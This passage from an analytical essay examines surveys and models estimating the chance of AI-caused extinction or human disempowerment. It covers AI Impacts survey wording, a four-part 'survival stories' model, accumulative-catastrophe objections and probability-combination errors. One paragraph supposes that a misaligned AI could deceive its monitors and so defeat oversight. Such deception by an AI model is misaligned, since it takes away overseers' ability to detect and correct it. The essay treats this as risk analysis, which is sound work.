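| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

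These figures aren't estimates of existential risk, because they would include a war that killed a billion people even if the survivors recovered, and exclude a peaceful but permanent loss of human control. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything this large could happen. That is a reason to doubt a sudden jump to mass death, but less of a reason to doubt a slow loss of human influence, which may produce no disaster for lawmakers to react to.

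### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed a much broader group, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2024 survey, published in 2026, more than half of 1,580 researchers put the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more. Alexander adds that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

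The result looks like an increase since 2023, when between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). That share varied with the wording of the question, so only answers to the same wording can safely be compared.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method, using the 2023 survey as its example. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered payment, and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 15% took part. Each respondent received one of three versions of the main question at random:

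- One asked for the chance that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or similar disempowerment.
- Another asked for the chance that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause it.
- The last was the same as the first, but limited to the next 100 years.

The median estimate was 5% for the first and last versions and 10% for the one about control. These probabilities are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome and so can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Naming a specific path may have made the danger easier to imagine. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the first version, more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates.

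All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts did this deliberately, to include outcomes that would be "effectively the end of humanity", but acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Several respondents wrote in other outcomes, which is some evidence that literal extinction is a small part.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the question and the influence of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on existential threats from AI. The results would also be too high if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts counters this concern by pointing out that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, so people already interested in the topic can't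 have produced it.

In other surveys, the estimates depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate on a similar question was 50.5%. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a survey from 2012–2014 found that people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% for technical researchers.

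### Survival stories

Instead of asking how AI might destroy humanity, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
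- **Oversight.** Some powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Sceptics therefore need to explain which of the four they are relying on, but they often attack each step of a doom scenario without doing so. Each of the four has its own difficulty. For example, a ban has to hold for thousands of years while many countries and companies would gain by breaking it, and oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more capable.

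To find the chance of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each way of surviving fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. One of their examples is somebody who has the most faith in alignment:

| Way of surviving | Chance it works, if the earlier ones fail | Chance it fails | Chance that everything so far has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 90% | 90% |
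| Cultural plateau | 20% | 80% | 72% |
| Alignment | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Oversight | 40% | 60% | 21.6% |

This person should put the chance of destruction at 21.6%. Someone who gave each way of surviving a 90% chance would get 0.01%, while someone who gave each a 10% chance would get about 66%, which is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues think the 90% estimates are unreasonable. Even if there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity, the chance of destruction stays below 5% only if alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases.

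The method is good at showing what an optimist has to believe, but its result depends partly on how many ways of surviving one lists. Four ways that each have a 50% chance of working leave a 6.25% risk, and eight would leave 0.4%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their list might be incomplete and that one could add an entry for other survival stories. Anyone who split "oversight" into two entries would have to give each a lower chance, or the risk would shrink just because the list was longer.

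Their "destruction" also differs from existential catastrophe as defined earlier. It covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of personal autonomy. It excludes a world governed by AI in which people keep much of their private freedom. If people could never regain any influence over that world, they would be permanently disempowered, so the chance of an existential catastrophe should be higher than the model's estimate.

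### Could humanity survive all four and still lose?

Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, objects that the model assumes decisive risks. In the model, humanity is safe if AI never becomes extremely powerful. But a plateau wouldn't prevent an accumulative catastrophe, because ordinary AI systems could still make society fragile. She compares such a catastrophe to a financial crisis in which many connected banks run down their reserves and then a shock exposes them all. No single bank has to be powerful enough to wreck the world economy.

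Her objection adds a term to the calculation:

P(destruction) = P(all four fail) + P(a plateau holds) × P(accumulative catastrophe, if a plateau holds)

The person who trusts alignment sees a 28% chance that one of the plateaus holds. If ordinary AI still had a 1% chance of destroying humanity in that case, the total risk would rise only from 21.6% to about 21.9%. The strong optimist sees a 99% chance that a plateau holds, so the same 1% would raise the total a hundredfold, from 0.01% to about 1%. The objection therefore matters most to people who feel safe because they expect AI progress to stop. How much it matters depends on whether an accumulative disaster could be permanent, which Kasirzadeh's story doesn't establish.

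Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would lead to a ban in time, although Cappelen and colleagues suggest that safety advocates could use a serious accident to win support for one. She argues that a system that is slowly becoming fragile may absorb every shock until it reaches a tipping point, giving no useful warning. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks introduced after the financial crisis, which check in advance whether banks could survive a severe shock.

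Cautious rules can also miss danger that builds up over many decisions. Suppose each new AI system adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, and a regulator blocks any system that adds more than 1%. The regulator would approve every system, but after 500 of them the combined risk would be nearly 5%. Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid serious risks of very great harm, leaves open whether it applies to each decision separately or to all of them together.

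### Adding and multiplying

Estimates for separate scenarios can mislead when somebody combines them. Adding them up tends to make the total too high, because one catastrophe can belong to several scenarios. A forecaster who counted the story in *AI 2027* once as a race between countries, once as a takeover and once as a biological attack would triple its probability. For two scenarios A and B, the correct rule is

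P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If scenarios A and B each have a 10% chance, and there is a 6% chance of a future that fits both descriptions, the chance of at least one is 14%, not 20%. The 2021 survey kept totals from exceeding 100% by having respondents divide up a fixed amount, but they still had to decide where a mixed case belonged. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts disagreed over a similar question. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others treated the non-AI dangers as separate.

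Multiplying tends to cause the opposite error. In the survival-stories table, the 40% for oversight has to be the chance that oversight works *after alignment has failed*. It would be easy to estimate instead how well oversight works on AI systems in general, most of which have no misaligned goals to conceal. If a misaligned system were also good at deceiving its monitors, the right figure might be 10%, and the chance of destruction would be 32.4% instead of 21.6%. Dependence can also reduce the risk, for example if a visible failure of alignment frightened governments into supporting better oversight.

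Carlsmith's 5% estimate came from multiplying the probabilities of six premises. *Threat Model Literature Review* describes it as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of those premises are false. Critics who find a long chain of steps improbable are often right about that chain, but they also have to consider other chains that lead to the same outcome.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

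According to Robbins, Pinker complains that such probabilities only express moods. The range of published estimates gives him some support. Grey and Segerie list figures from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They note that people also mean different things by "doom", so some of this disagreement is about definitions.

AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues told people the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), then asked them to estimate extinction risk in the form "1 in X". The estimates were nearly a million times lower than with the usual question. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, nobody else has found this effect, and that people who meant a tiny chance would more naturally have written 0% or 1% than 5%. Both points are reasonable, but an estimate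 that might change a millionfold with the wording is a very poor measure of the risk.

Forecasts about AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, since no one would be left to check an extinction forecast that came true. But experts have disagreed widely about AI's abilities too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

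AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' forecasts are probably not very reliable, but argues that policy decisions are bets on the future whether or not anybody states the odds. Suppose a safety measure would halve the chance p of a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the cost of the measure. The measure is worth its cost if

p / 2 × 1,000 > 1

or whenever p is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects it because the risk is too small is betting that p is lower than that, even if she refuses to name a figure. Pinker could accept this and still deny that averaging people's guesses would help her decide.

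How precisely the minister needs to know the risk depends on what the measure costs. For this cheap measure, her decision is the same whether the risk is 5% or 30%. But if a measure cost a fifth as much as the catastrophe, as some people think a very long halt to AI development might, halving the risk would be worth it only if the risk were above 40% to begin with. If she thought it was somewhere between 10% and 60%, she would have to decide on other grounds, because none of these surveys can narrow that range.
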